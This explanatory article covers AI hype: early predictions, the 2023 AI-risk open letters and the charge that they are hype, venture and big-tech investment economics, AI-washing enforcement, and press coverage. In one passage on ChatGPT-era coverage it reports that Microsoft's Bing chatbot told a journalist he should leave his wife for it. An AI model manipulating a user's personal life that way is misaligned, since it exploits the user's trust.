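# AI hype: how it is generated and sustained, and whether AI safety advocates amplify it

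## What AI hype is and what the dispute over safety warnings is about

AI hype is promotion that raises expectations of artificial intelligence beyond what the available evidence supports. Executives, investors, researchers, journalists and politicians all produce it, and it is nearly as old as the field, which got its name in 1955. Since 2023, critics have also applied the word to warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. They argue, roughly, that saying AI could end the world makes the technology and the companies selling it look impressive. Many of the people giving these warnings reply that they believe what they are saying. The dispute has lasted more than three years, partly because participants are often answering different questions.

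### What counts as hype

Under this definition, whether a claim is hype depends on the evidence its maker had at the time. Later events don't change that, even if a careful forecast fails or an unsupported boast comes true. Some scholars use the word neutrally for any wave of high expectations, so when they call something hype they are hardly accusing anyone.

People can exaggerate what a system does now, how soon it will do more, or what that will be worth. Terry Winograd's 1971 program SHRDLU is an example of the first kind. It answered typed questions about a simulated table of toy blocks, and the published dialogue gave the impression that the computer understood English. Thomas Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that Winograd later said he had scripted the dialogue carefully and that the program was never reliable, even when dealing with its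 blocks. Elon Musk provides an example about timing in a clip that opens Hendrix's podcast *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (2026). He says AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and "no later than next year". The only reason he gives in the clip is AI's rate of progress.

Claims about worth are harder to assess, since they depend on customers and costs as well as on the machine. A system that does everything its maker claims can still lose money for its buyer. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski (2024), in *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence*, list promises that AI will relieve shortages of skilled workers, improve traffic flow and help with the climate crisis. They object that these promises leave out the cost of installing the systems, maintaining the data and reorganising work around them.

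The same authors explain that a speaker can move from one kind of claim to another because "AI" is a loose term. It covers both a narrow product and the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Listeners then credit the product with the abilities expected of AGI.

### Why statements about the future matter

A branch of sociology studies the effects of such claims. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that many ventures in science and technology depend on promises for momentum, especially before a product reaches the market, when investors must keep paying for something nobody has yet shown to be useful. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, is the field's best-known introduction. Its main claim is that statements about the future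 change what people do in the present. When a laboratory promises a result and a funder pays for it, rival laboratories see the money and adjust their plans, and a government may feel it needs a policy. The promise has these effects whether or not it is accurate, and it may help make itself true or attract a great deal of money to work that fails.

Some direct evidence of this in AI comes from *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023), which draws on interviews with 25 specialists in Britain, mostly about the years just before the present boom. They complained that hype could harm their research by leading people to expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to make slightly exaggerated promises to win over investors and secure funds. The sample is small and limited to one country, but this admission went against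 the specialists' own interest, which makes it easier to believe.

A warning is also a statement about the future. On this theory, it can influence funding and policy just as a promise can, whether or not the person giving it is sincere.

The consultancy Gartner's "hype cycle" is a curve on which expectations for a technology climb to a peak, drop into a trough of disillusionment and then rise gently to a plateau of productive use. The curve is an illustration, not a tested law. Its height corresponds to no measured quantity, analysts place each technology on it by judgement, and no rule determines which technologies will climb out of the trough, so almost any outcome fits. Haigh describes two technologies of the 1980s that began much alike, with bold ideas, impressive prototypes and start-up companies close to universities. Relational databases became standard equipment in business, while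 expert systems, discussed below, collapsed as an industry. Galanos adds that hype about AI tends to move from one social group to another rather than fade as the curve implies.

### Early predictions and what became of them

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, spoke at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had written the talk with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the talk's four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion "unless the rules bar it from competition", a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and a computer would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. The fourth prediction was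 about theories in psychology.

The chess prediction essentially came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. In an email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

Several other famous quotations from the period are weaker evidence than their frequent use suggests. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that was then investigating risks from advanced AI and had an interest in whether old failures discredit new forecasts. One is Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the next sentence, Simon says that people would keep their greatest comparative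 advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and services that need face-to-face contact. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind. The context softens Simon's prediction about the job market more than his technical claim, which was plainly wrong by 1980.

The best-known quotation may be an invention. Brad Darrach's 1970 Life magazine article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quotes Marvin Minsky of MIT predicting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and according to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, he wrote a long rebuttal. The article opens with an eyewitness account of the robot at work, but Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that his team never demonstrated anything for Darrach. Darrach also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong. Minsky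 did make a rash prediction in his own 1967 book, where he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Darrach's article pairs the promise of abundance with a warning that machines might take control and, "if we're lucky", keep people as pets. That warning is also attributed to Minsky and is open to the same doubt. So magazine readers saw the promise and the threat together half a century before the companies now under suspicion had products to sell.

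The most outspoken people did not represent the views of the field as a whole. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, reported by Muehlhauser, 27 per cent expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, and 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50.

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. He described the resulting *Lighthill Report* (1973) as a lay person's impression after two months of reading and talking to researchers. Lighthill divided the field into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that consisted largely of building robots. He found respectable if often disappointing progress in the first two and much less in the bridge, which justified treating AI as one subject. British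 academic confidence in AI fell sharply and took almost a decade to recover.

Histories often call this the first "AI winter", a period when AI loses funding and trust. Haigh argues that it didn't happen, because the research community as a whole grew steadily through the 1970s. Both accounts can be right if the damage was mainly in Britain.

The next boom was in expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules. The showpiece was XCON, which turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into manufacturing configurations. Its first release had 480 rules, and DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who co-founded three companies in the field, campaigned for public money by warning that Japan would otherwise overtake the United States in computing. According to Haigh, the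 campaign was a great success, and government spending fed the boom.

The buyers then found that they had to hire new experts to maintain software meant to replace experts. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems, and few other companies could afford that. DARPA, the American military's research agency, had given up its flagship self-driving land vehicle project at the end of 1987. AI researchers had anticipated the trouble. At a conference panel in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case, an "AI Winter", which then happened.

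The expert system XCON did its job, but people exaggerated what such systems would be worth to everyone else. Muehlhauser concludes that the enthusiasm of the 1980s had little to do with human-level machines. Simon's error in 1957 was about timing. The claim that "AI has always been overhyped" combines these two different errors. It is also weak evidence about the present because, as Conversable Economist fairly points out, excessive optimism in 1957 does not prove later optimism unfounded.

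### The two open letters of 2023

The present dispute developed around two short documents. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks from technology, published "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter whose signatories called for a six-month halt to work on AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. No halt followed, and in May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a single 22-word sentence stating that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Over 350 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI researcher, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

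Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* collects several immediate replies to the May statement. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harms of existing systems, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". DAIR repeated its answer to the March letter, which pointed to harms that companies were already causing. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to a man in a quarrel who shouts "hold me back!" Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. He also said that many people in AI had been voicing the statement's concerns in private.

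People who give these warnings are usually called "AI safety advocates", but their roles are very different. Altman runs a company that sells AI. Researchers at such companies may share his worries but not his power. Hinton had left Google earlier that month and spoke as an independent scientist. Hendrycks leads a campaigning organisation, and funders such as Open Philanthropy support organisations like his. A frightening statement may bring a chief executive customers and a campaign group donations, while a professor may gain little beyond attention. Proving one signatory's motive therefore does little to establish another's. DAIR's researchers also want safer AI, but the label does not normally include them because their warnings are not about catastrophe.

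### What "doom is hype" can mean

The slogan packs together at least four questions, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. What do the speakers intend? Private remarks bear on this, and so do sacrifices that a person would not make for show.
2. Do the warnings raise money and sales? That depends on how investors and customers behave, whatever the speaker hoped for.
3. Do they shift attention or regulation, either away from present harms or towards rules that suit large companies?
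4. Are the expectations behind them too high? Only the record of what AI systems do, set against what people forecast, can settle that.

People who say the warnings work as advertising are mainly answering the question about money, though they often add a view about intentions. Lee Vinsel uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's promotional claims and turns them into risks, which critics can do in good faith.

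In his essay, Rushkoff blamed "hype, ill-will, marketing, and paranoia" for the coverage of AI and called the statement a bluff. But when Popular Science asked him to sum up, he wrote of the signatories, "They mean well. Most of them." The two views are compatible if the first is about the statement's effect and the second is about the motives of most signatories.

Simon stood by his predictions four decades later, when he had nothing left to promote, so he was very probably sincere, but his dates were badly wrong. Feigenbaum's warnings about Japan brought in public money for a technology that then disappointed, and they would have had the same effect whether or not he believed everything he said.

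Conversely, a warning that is not hype can still lead people to buy shares. Suppose a scientist with no stake in any company warns that AI models will soon be able to break into computer networks. An investor reads the warning and buys shares in a company that builds them, and two years later the models can do it. The warning was not hype by the definition, because the scientist was honest and the expectation was sound.

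## How companies and investors turn promises about AI into money

Investors who fund a product based on a promise have to decide some months later whether the work has gone well enough to continue. Sociologists have studied this process in biotechnology, nanotechnology, hydrogen fuel and AI.

### From promise to milestone

In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) argued that people turn promises about a technology into requirements. For example, the founders of an imaginary start-up say that their software will do the work of an insurance office. A venture capital fund, which buys stakes in young companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously, invests $10 million. The fund's partners turn the promise into milestones. Within a year, the software must settle 60 per cent of simple claims without help, and two insurers must have signed contracts. The founders then hire people and organise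 the work to meet these milestones.

At the end of the year the partners compare the results with the milestones. If the software settles 70 per cent of claims, the founders can make a bigger promise and sell their next shares at a higher price. If it settles 40 per cent, they may weaken the promise and say the software will help clerks rather than replace them. The fund can also withdraw, which would probably end both the company and the promise. Otherwise the process repeats with a new promise and new milestones.

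Joly and Le Renard (2021) call the people who craft such promises "promise entrepreneurs". Their promises have to be legitimate, meaning they offer to solve a problem society cares about, and credible. To be credible, a promise first needs the support of specialists, because it cannot withstand opposition without them, as Joly explains in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*. Promoters can make a promise more credible by presenting technical progress as a law of nature. The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It describes what engineers and their funders managed to do, but someone who hears it called a law may assume the next advance is certain and ask only when it will come.

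Sponsors often respond to a missed milestone by accepting a new promise. *Arenas of Expectations for Hydrogen Technologies* describes an extreme case involving metal hydrides, solids that absorb hydrogen. A vehicle could carry its fuel in them instead of in a tank of gas or liquid. The researchers developing metal hydrides kept them on hydrogen research agendas for more than 40 years by persuading sponsors of their future potential, although the technology remained underdeveloped.

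The sponsors can have good reason to go along with this. Suppose that the insurance start-up has spent its $10 million and needs another $5 million to finish. The chance of success has fallen from 40 per cent to 15 per cent, but success would still be worth $100 million to the fund. The second payment then has an expected payoff of $15 million, so the fund should make it, regardless of the $10 million already spent. The weak point is the 15 per cent estimate, because it usually comes from the founders, who know the software best but will lose their company if the fund stops paying.

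Another reason, according to Joly, is that broad promises do not face the tests that narrow ones do. A trial can show that a particular gene therapy fails but not that "biotechnology" has failed, so promoters can move their hopes to the next treatment. But when gene therapy disappointed, social scientists and the American drug regulator both looked more critically at the promise of biotechnology as a whole. Joly also complains that Gartner's hype cycle makes disappointment look natural, so nobody has to answer for promising too much.

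These case studies don't establish how often sponsors renew a promise or give up. In the 1980s, many buyers of expert systems gave up within a few years. They had working products whose costs they could count, while research sponsors often have nothing so definite to judge by.

### Deep hype and promises about AGI

The date of AGI is uncertain, and people disagree about what would count as reaching it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) calls long-term overpromising of this kind "deep hype". Promoters of AGI promise a transformation of civilisation at some undefined point in the future, which is nearly impossible to verify now. Deep hype can hold attention and investment for much longer than ordinary hype about a product or breakthrough, which fades if the product disappoints.

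He finds nine kinds of uncertainty in the statements of AGI's promoters and critics. Four are about the technology: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would earn money. The other five are about its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Each lets promoters revise their promises without abandoning them. If a system passes a proposed test for AGI and the economy carries on as before, a promoter can say that the test was too easy. If AGI doesn't arrive by the predicted date, a promoter can keep the goal and move the date.

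Belsunces Gonçalves cites a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. This milestone can be checked against financial accounts, but it defines a scientific goal by its financial return, so the only purpose it gives for the investment is to make more money.

He also thinks promoters gain from describing AGI as both close and distant, because investors have to hurry if it is close, and nobody can yet complain that it hasn't arrived if it is distant. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI, partly to supply the money and computing to reach AGI. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion from SoftBank and others, then the largest funding round by a private technology company, at a valuation of $300 billion.

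The account explains well how a promise can survive for decades, but it is less convincing as proof that AGI is such a promise. Belsunces Gonçalves picks statements that suit a theory and does not test them against a comparison group. For example, he says that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles, but he does not compare the dates of forecasts with the dates of funding rounds. He also wrongly places the "Pause Giant AI Experiments" letter six days after Sam Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023, although the letter came out in March.

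A larger difficulty is that he treats a disputed question as settled. He acknowledges early on that the feasibility of AGI is in dispute, but in the discussion he calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". If that were established, the promises would certainly be hype. Since it isn't, the charge has to rest on how confident the promoters are and what evidence they have. His own paper includes some of that evidence. OpenAI researchers published work in 2020 suggesting that larger models would perform better, and he accepts that ChatGPT's success reinforced the claim. Investors in 2023 therefore had evidence they could check, though it couldn't establish whether the improvement would continue all the way to AGI.

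### What one percentage point of belief is worth

Promises that nobody can test would do little harm if they were worth little money. The following example, with invented figures, shows why they can be worth a great deal. Suppose that AGI would be worth $20 trillion to the owners of the companies that built it, and that investors put the chance of this at 5 per cent. The expected value is the size of the outcome multiplied by its probability:

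$20 trillion × 0.05 = $1 trillion

An impressive demonstration then persuades the investors that the chance is 6 per cent:

$20 trillion × 0.06 = $1.2 trillion

Raising investors' belief by one percentage point has added $200 billion. Because the investors would have to wait for their money, they should discount it to what it is worth today. At 10 per cent a year for ten years, $200 billion shrinks to about $77 billion. A company that expected to own a tenth of the market would still gain nearly $8 billion in value from the demonstration.

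By comparison, if accounting software would be worth $2 billion if it succeeded, the same one-point increase in its chance of success adds $20 million to its value. Customers will also find out within a year whether the software can do their accounts, whereas investors have no experiment today that could show whether the chance of AGI is 5 per cent or 6. The claims that promoters stand to gain most from are therefore also the hardest for their listeners to check.

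Companies and investors can also benefit when a claim can't be tested for years. A start-up that raises money every 18 months can do so six times before a main claim about something ten years away can be checked, and its early investors may have sold their shares by then.

The claim may still be true. If 6 per cent is the right figure, an investor who sticks to 5 has undervalued the industry by $200 billion. A sceptic who mistakenly talks investors down to 4 per cent does as much damage in the other direction. With this much money at stake, people have a reason to exaggerate, and honest people have the same reason to speak up.

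Venture capital also encourages hype. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told Politico in December 2023 that "the venture capital business model needs to be understood as requiring hype", a remark that opens Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI*. A fund might put $5 million into each of 20 companies. If 19 fail and one returns 40 times the money, the fund's $100 million becomes $200 million. A company that dependably doubled its $5 million would make a profit large enough to cover only one failure. The partners therefore look for founders who might return 40 times the investment, and founders learn to describe their companies that way.

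Belsunces Gonçalves goes further and says that venture investors explicitly encourage entrepreneurs to overpromise. Some surely do, but "requiring hype" is too strong if hype means going beyond the evidence. A venture fund requires a chance of an enormous return, and founders occasionally have good evidence of one.

### Fear of missing out

Large companies worry instead that a rival will get there first. Joly observes that promoters regularly pair a promise with a warning to act quickly, because latecomers will find no place left. European governments, for example, often hear that they will be unable to afford their social model if they fall behind. In AI the rival is often China. Belsunces Gonçalves cites both the comparison of AGI to nuclear weapons in American military circles and the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project, which President Trump endorsed.

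The fear can be reasonable even for a board that doubts the promise. Suppose that keeping up with a competitor costs $100 billion, and that a company which holds back will lose $800 billion of business if the technology succeeds. It is then worth spending the money as long as the chance of success is above 12.5 per cent. The competitor's directors can do the same sum. Each company will probably take the other's spending as a sign of confidence, when both may simply be insuring themselves. (These figures are invented as well.)

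Career incentives also encourage executives to invest, because missing a successful boom is harder to justify than wasting money when every competitor did the same.

Joly's work also suggests that a race to develop a technology can bring about the success its participants expected. A technology that many people use becomes cheaper to produce, its makers learn from experience, and others build products that fit it. Alternatives that nobody funded early fall further behind until they are no longer real options. The winner's success then looks inevitable, although the neglected alternatives might have done better with the same support. Heavy spending on one AI method would therefore produce some success even if a better method were available.

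### How much the companies are spending

The best public measure of these bets is capital spending, the money that companies put into long-lived assets such as buildings and computer chips. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta between July and September 2026, which is 84 per cent more than a year earlier and equal to 84 per cent of what they spent in the whole of 2024. He also tracks what the companies say they will spend in 2026:

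| Company | Forecast in January ($ billion) | Forecast in July ($ billion) | Forecast in October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same October range. The totals include some spending unrelated to AI, though most of the third quarter's money went on chips and data centres, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting. The summary's total for the quarter is slightly lower, at $207 billion.

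Until recently, these companies could pay for all this out of their ordinary business and have a lot left over. A Turkish market report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, compares the four companies' capital spending with the cash their operations brought in. In the first nine months of 2025, operations brought in $144.3 billion more than the companies invested. In the same months of 2026, the surplus was only $1.3 billion, because operations brought in $498 billion and the companies invested $496.7 billion. Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, bought back more than $66 billion of their own shares in the 2025 period and none in the 2026 period.

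The four-company total combines very different results. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over in the third quarter after capital spending. The other three had a combined shortfall of $45.2 billion, according to Finance.ua, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. Meta's shortfall was its first since it went public in 2012.

Companies in this position borrow money. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the same four and the software company Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they would have available. The exact numbers deserve caution because LaC News24 is a regional Italian news outlet repeating a bank's forecast, but the trend matches the companies' own results.

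Some of the money comes from suppliers. Meta has announced plans to issue $95 billion of securities with backing from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, all of which make chips for data centres. In an earlier example, Microsoft supplied OpenAI with both funds and computing. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a customer, and the customer spends it on the chipmaker's products. The sale is real, but no outside buyer has yet paid for anything the chips produce. The chipmaker gains from both the sale and the investment if such buyers appear, but otherwise it loses the investment and the customer's future orders together.

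These figures are not equally reliable. Auditors examine an American company's annual accounts in full but only review its quarterly ones, so the third-quarter results are unaudited. The companies' spending plans are forecasts, which they can change at any time. Revenue "run rates", which scale up a recent period's revenue to a full year, need still more care. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, took in $46 billion in the third quarter, a run rate of $184 billion. That is a reasonable guide for a large business with steady customers. But when a young AI company multiplies its best month by 12, the result is unaudited and assumes that no customer will leave. Outsiders often have few other figures for private companies.

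### The case that the spending is rational

Customers are buying more cloud services. AWS grew by 39 per cent in a year, and LaC News24 reports that Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew by 48 per cent. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong cloud growth at both companies. The one reduction in the table above is also consistent with strong demand, because Microsoft attributed it to other companies delivering capacity late and still wanted more capacity.

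The hydrogen researchers, by contrast, had no paying customers. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that deep hype often draws investment "without delivering tangible progress", but that is a poor description of businesses growing this fast, whatever one thinks of AGI. A company that doubted AGI altogether could still build data centres to serve its existing customers. It could also expect the data centres to keep some value if a particular AI product failed, because they have many uses.

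Growth in cloud revenue shows that customers are paying for computing, but some of those customers are AI companies spending their investors' money. If those investors lost confidence, part of the demand would disappear.

Profits are also a poor early warning. When a company buys chips for $60 billion and expects them to last six years, it pays the cash at once but records a cost of only $10 billion a year. Profits can therefore reach new highs while cash runs short, as happened in the third quarter of 2026. The company records the rest of the cost in later years, even if the revenue doesn't come. If the chips go out of date in three years, the annual cost was really $20 billion and the early profits were too high.

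After the third-quarter results, the companies lost almost $900 billion of combined market value, Finance.ua reports. Alphabet's shares fell by 13 per cent, partly because its managers admitted that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot do not yet earn as much from advertising as traditional search links. Amazon's shares fell by 7 per cent despite the growth of AWS, while those of Microsoft, which had spare cash, were roughly unchanged. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) sums up the results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon as strong demand and "monstrous" spending.

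Investors distinguished between companies that could pay for their AI plans and those that would need to borrow. If they had been swayed by hype, they would presumably have rewarded the biggest spenders. One week of trading is weak evidence, and the same investors had supplied the money for years, but it counts against the idea that a company can raise its share price just by announcing a larger AI budget.

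The spending to date looks like a defensible bet on existing demand, but the next step is more speculative. Going from $740 billion to more than $1 trillion in a year makes sense only if demand keeps growing very fast, and by then the companies will rely on lenders who must also believe that it will. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX, which listed its shares in June, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, mostly betting on customers it does not yet have.

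### When an AI claim becomes fraud

Regulators have mostly pursued false claims about what a product does now, rather than such forecasts. These claims are commonly called AI-washing, a term for false or exaggerated statements to investors or customers about a company's use of AI.

In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, announced settlements with two investment advisers. Delphia had claimed that it used machine learning on its clients' data to help choose investments, but the SEC found that it had no such capability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", which the SEC found to be false. Delphia paid a civil penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

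The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, announced five cases in September 2024 under the name Operation AI Comply. DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. Three cases concerned schemes that promised people an income from online shops and cited AI in their sales pitch. The FTC alleged that customers of one, Ascend Ecom, had lost at least $25 million. The fifth case was different because it concerned a writing tool that apparently worked but could produce fake reviews.

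Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, told investors that its AI could complete purchases on any retail site without human help, and he raised more than $40 million. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, each punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and the SEC filed a civil suit. They alleged that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines were completing the purchases by hand.

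The penalties for the two advisers and DoNotPay were small enough for a well-funded company to treat as a marketing cost. A criminal charge is more serious and may well make founders more careful about describing a product that already exists, but it will do less to restrain promises about the future. American securities law gives listed companies considerable protection in private lawsuits over forward-looking statements that carry meaningful warnings. Investigators could check Nate's claim by counting the purchases its software completed, but if Saniger had promised only that the app would be fully automatic within five years, prosecutors would have had to show that he didn't believe it or that he had hidden something investors needed to know.

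## How the press, researchers and viral essays spread expectations

Most people hear AI companies' promises secondhand, from reporters, scientists explaining new results, or strangers whose posts have reached millions. These sources can add to a promise, leave out its conditions, or challenge it. Before ChatGPT, leading American newspapers challenged these promises more often than accounts of AI hype usually suggest.

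### How ChatGPT became a sensation

*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) seeks to explain the excitement that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Bareis read the websites of six chatbots, including earlier versions from the Internet Archive. He also read blog posts, tweets and interviews from 17 well-known figures, among them Altman, Musk and Hinton, and 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. He used a hermeneutic method, interpreting the texts closely for metaphors, stories and appeals to emotion, and did not count how often each occurred.

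Bareis describes four "building blocks" of the hype. One is "strategic ignorance", his term for presenting a chatbot as a source of knowledge. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which generates text by predicting likely next words, so it can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. By greeting users with "Ask me anything", OpenAI promised more than the program could deliver. Bareis goes too far, though, when he adds that everything such a model writes is fictional, since the text it predicts can be true. He also notes that Google, IBM and the French company Mistral designed more sober pages for their chatbots.

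"The weird and eerie" covers alarm at chatbots that seemed to have a dark side. In February 2023 the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife for it. Readers could find this frightening and still conclude that Microsoft had built something with desires of its own.

A third theme, "the battle", presents technology giants as fighting for supremacy, as in the New York Times headline "Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever". Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, was more cautious, telling the newspaper that he sometimes worried when people used the word "race". But the competition was real. Hinton, then at Google, said the company could not just let Bing take over from its search engine.

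"Crossing the line of the normal" means describing AI as either an apocalypse or a quasi-religious mission. Bareis's main example is the two open letters from 2023. Politicians soon took up the language. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. In May 2025 she said that AI would approach human reasoning the following year, rather than around 2050 as people had expected. Scientists and campaign groups criticised her for hyping AI.

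These examples show that the four themes were present, but not how common they were. Bareis's search for "chatbot" alone returned 723 articles, and he kept those that dealt with what chatbots could do. He also claims that the people who drive hype don't care whether their statements are true, which nobody can establish from public statements alone. The 17 people he covers are unlikely to share one attitude to the truth, since they range from Marc Andreessen, an investor who wrote a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", to Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, scientists who signed the extinction statement.

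### What newspapers printed before ChatGPT

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed 208 articles about AI published between 1 July 2021 and 30 June 2022: 100 from the Wall Street Journal, 60 from the New York Times and 48 from the Washington Post. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables, including whether benefits or costs dominated and whom the journalist cited. They also recorded hype rhetoric, meaning extremely positive or grandiose expectations, and disappointment rhetoric, meaning statements that AI had fallen short of earlier expectations. The coders agreed closely on a subset of articles used as a check.

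Benefits dominated in 46 per cent of the articles and costs in 37 per cent. Most articles contained neither hype nor disappointment rhetoric, and disappointment was more common than hype. In 2021, the New York Times called IBM's Watson, once famous for winning a television quiz, a sobering example of "technological hype and hubris". More than half the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings. Only five mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Hype mostly appeared in a sentence or two connected to someone from industry with a stake in the product.

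The three newspapers differed a good deal. Benefits dominated in 58 per cent of the Wall Street Journal's articles, 38 per cent of the New York Times's and 29 per cent of the Washington Post's. The choice of sources went with an even larger difference:

| Whom the article cited | Articles | Benefits dominated | Costs dominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
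| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

"Invested" people include university researchers discussing their own systems as well as companies selling theirs. An article's topic may determine both its sources and its tone, so the gap doesn't establish that quoting a developer makes an article favourable. A journalist covering a product launch will naturally contact the company, while one covering a biased hiring tool will look for critics. Journalists can also supply the criticism themselves. Costs still dominated in 38 per cent of New York Times articles that cited only invested people, against 7 per cent of such articles in the Wall Street Journal.

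Vicsek and colleagues found mostly cautious coverage and Bareis found a spectacle, but they can both be right. Vicsek and colleagues studied a year that ended five months before ChatGPT appeared, when AI coverage had dipped from its 2019 peak. Coverage surged in 2023. The two studies also weigh articles differently. A coder gives a dull report on warehouse software the same weight as Roose's conversation with Bing, whereas someone explaining a sensation will concentrate on the most widely shared article. Both findings could therefore hold for a newspaper that published nine sober articles and one startling one in the same week.

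Vicsek and colleagues also define hype differently from Bareis. They reserve the word for positive expectations, so their coders would probably have classed Roose's article under costs, while Bareis treats the article as hype because it made the chatbot look powerful. Vicsek and colleagues recognise this gap and suggest that future studies include "doomsday hype", which combines very high expectations of AI with predictions of catastrophe. Measuring how much newspaper coverage changed after ChatGPT would require applying the same coding to articles from before and after its release.

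### Why journalists rely on companies

Researchers were already complaining about company influence on AI news in the 2010s. Vicsek and colleagues cite a 2018 factsheet on the British media, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate*, as finding that business interests heavily shaped coverage. Critics said this trend played down the risks. Coverage later became more critical, but journalists continued to rely on business sources. In the 2021–22 sample, 155 of the 208 articles cited someone from a company or business, while eight cited an activist.

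The pattern continued after ChatGPT. *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin, 2025) summarises several newer studies. One found that Chinese news outlets amplified enthusiasm for ChatGPT, despite limited access to it in China, and repeatedly relied on technology companies and executives as sources. Another found that leading newspapers in the United States, Brazil and the Netherlands did not fundamentally question the assumption that AI will change society. The complaint is that journalists treated this assumption as settled, though it may well be correct.

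News organisations, which have to report on whether AI is worth the money, also stand to gain from the excitement because adopting AI makes them look modern. According to a study cited by Lewis and colleagues, Associated Press staff found it easier to win approval and resources when they described their plans as "AI projects" and attached them to an existing AI initiative.

### How research language overstates results

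Reporters who rely on research rather than company spokespeople can still pick up exaggerations. Thais (2024) argues in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* that AI researchers bear a large share of the responsibility for hype, which she defines as any claim about a system without empirical or rigorous theoretical support. This covers descriptions as well as forecasts. A researcher can report that a model scored well on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, but claiming on that basis that the model "understands language" would be hype by her definition, because the test did not measure that.

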